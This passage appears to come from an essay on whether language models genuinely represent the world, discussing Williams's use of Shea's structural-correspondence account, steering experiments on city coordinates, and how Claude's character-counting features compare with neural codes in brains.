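A language model trained only on text has never encountered a month, a colour or a city, which is a further problem for the claim that its circle of months represents the calendar. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) imagined an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. It might reply sensibly about coconuts without being able to represent a coconut.

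Structural correspondence seems to explain how a model could represent things it has no direct contact with, because its internal states can still match their structure. Researchers have found such matches in several models. Activity for colour words partly mirrors the similarities between colours, and weighted sums of activity can recover the latitude and longitude of places. But Williams argues that these matches don't show that the models represent colours or places. A match may be a coincidence or a side effect. For example, the model may rely on a match with the statistics of colour words, which themselves partly mirror the similarities between colours.

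Williams therefore applies Shea's conditions to language models. This requires a standard of success, which he, like Shea, takes from the process that stabilised the system's behaviour.

For a language model, this process is training. At first, a model learns to predict the next token in existing text, so an answer succeeds if it is probable. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard, "Warsaw" would still succeed. Many models then go through a second stage, in which people rate their answers for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Williams argues that true answers succeed in this stage because they are true, so models trained this way can have tasks that involve facts about the world. One could reply that the training rewards whatever the raters believe, since a rater who had not heard about Kraków would approve of "Warsaw". The argument is therefore stronger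 for facts that raters can check.

Williams also proposes an experiment to separate the two kinds of match. In text, "Australia" may appear with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", its capital. A researcher could adjust the model's activity to match either the true country-capital pairs or the pairs most common in text more closely, then see which change improves performance more. A model trained only to predict text might still benefit from the true pairs, since it could use the facts to predict what people write.

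Chen and colleagues (2023) took a step in this direction. They pushed a model's activity for a city towards or away from the point that fitted the city's true coordinates, then asked the model which country the city was in. Pushing the activity away made the answers much worse, while pushing it closer helped only slightly, as Gładziejewski and Miłkowski predict when a match is already good. But Williams points out that the two models had learnt only to predict text, so the test should have measured probable answers rather than true ones. Chen and colleagues also didn't test a match with word statistics as an alternative to the match with true coordinates.

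Counting characters largely avoids this problem. The length of a line is a fact about the text, and training directly rewarded correct line breaks. Since the text is the part of the world being represented, it doesn't matter whether success means predicting text or describing the world. The character-counting curve is therefore a clearer case of structural representation than the circle of months, whose order matches both the calendar and the way people write about it.

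### How far the comparison with brains goes

The closest resemblance to neural populations is in the form of the code. The tuning curves for character counts overlap and widen at larger counts, as in biological codes for number. Other features in Claude respond when a certain number of characters remain, and Gurnee and colleagues compare them to boundary cells, which fire when an animal is a certain distance from a wall. Both Claude and the fly's steering circuit compare two quantities by shifting one code against another.

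Unlike a place cell, which is a single neuron that an electrode can record, a count feature is a direction across many units, which researchers had to find with a dictionary. The question of which unit in Claude detects a count of 42 may therefore have no useful answer. The order of units within a layer also doesn't matter the way the layout of cortex does, since the network has no wires to keep short.

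In a head-direction ring, each new estimate of position depends on the last one, whereas Claude can look back at the line break for every new token. Gurnee and colleagues found that heads in the first layer estimate the number of characters since the break by counting about four for each token, then correct for unusually long or short tokens. Five of these heads gave a fairly good estimate, and heads in the next layer improved it. Claude doesn't need to keep a bump of activity stable from one token to the next, so the tests on sleeping mice and on flies in the dark have no counterpart here.
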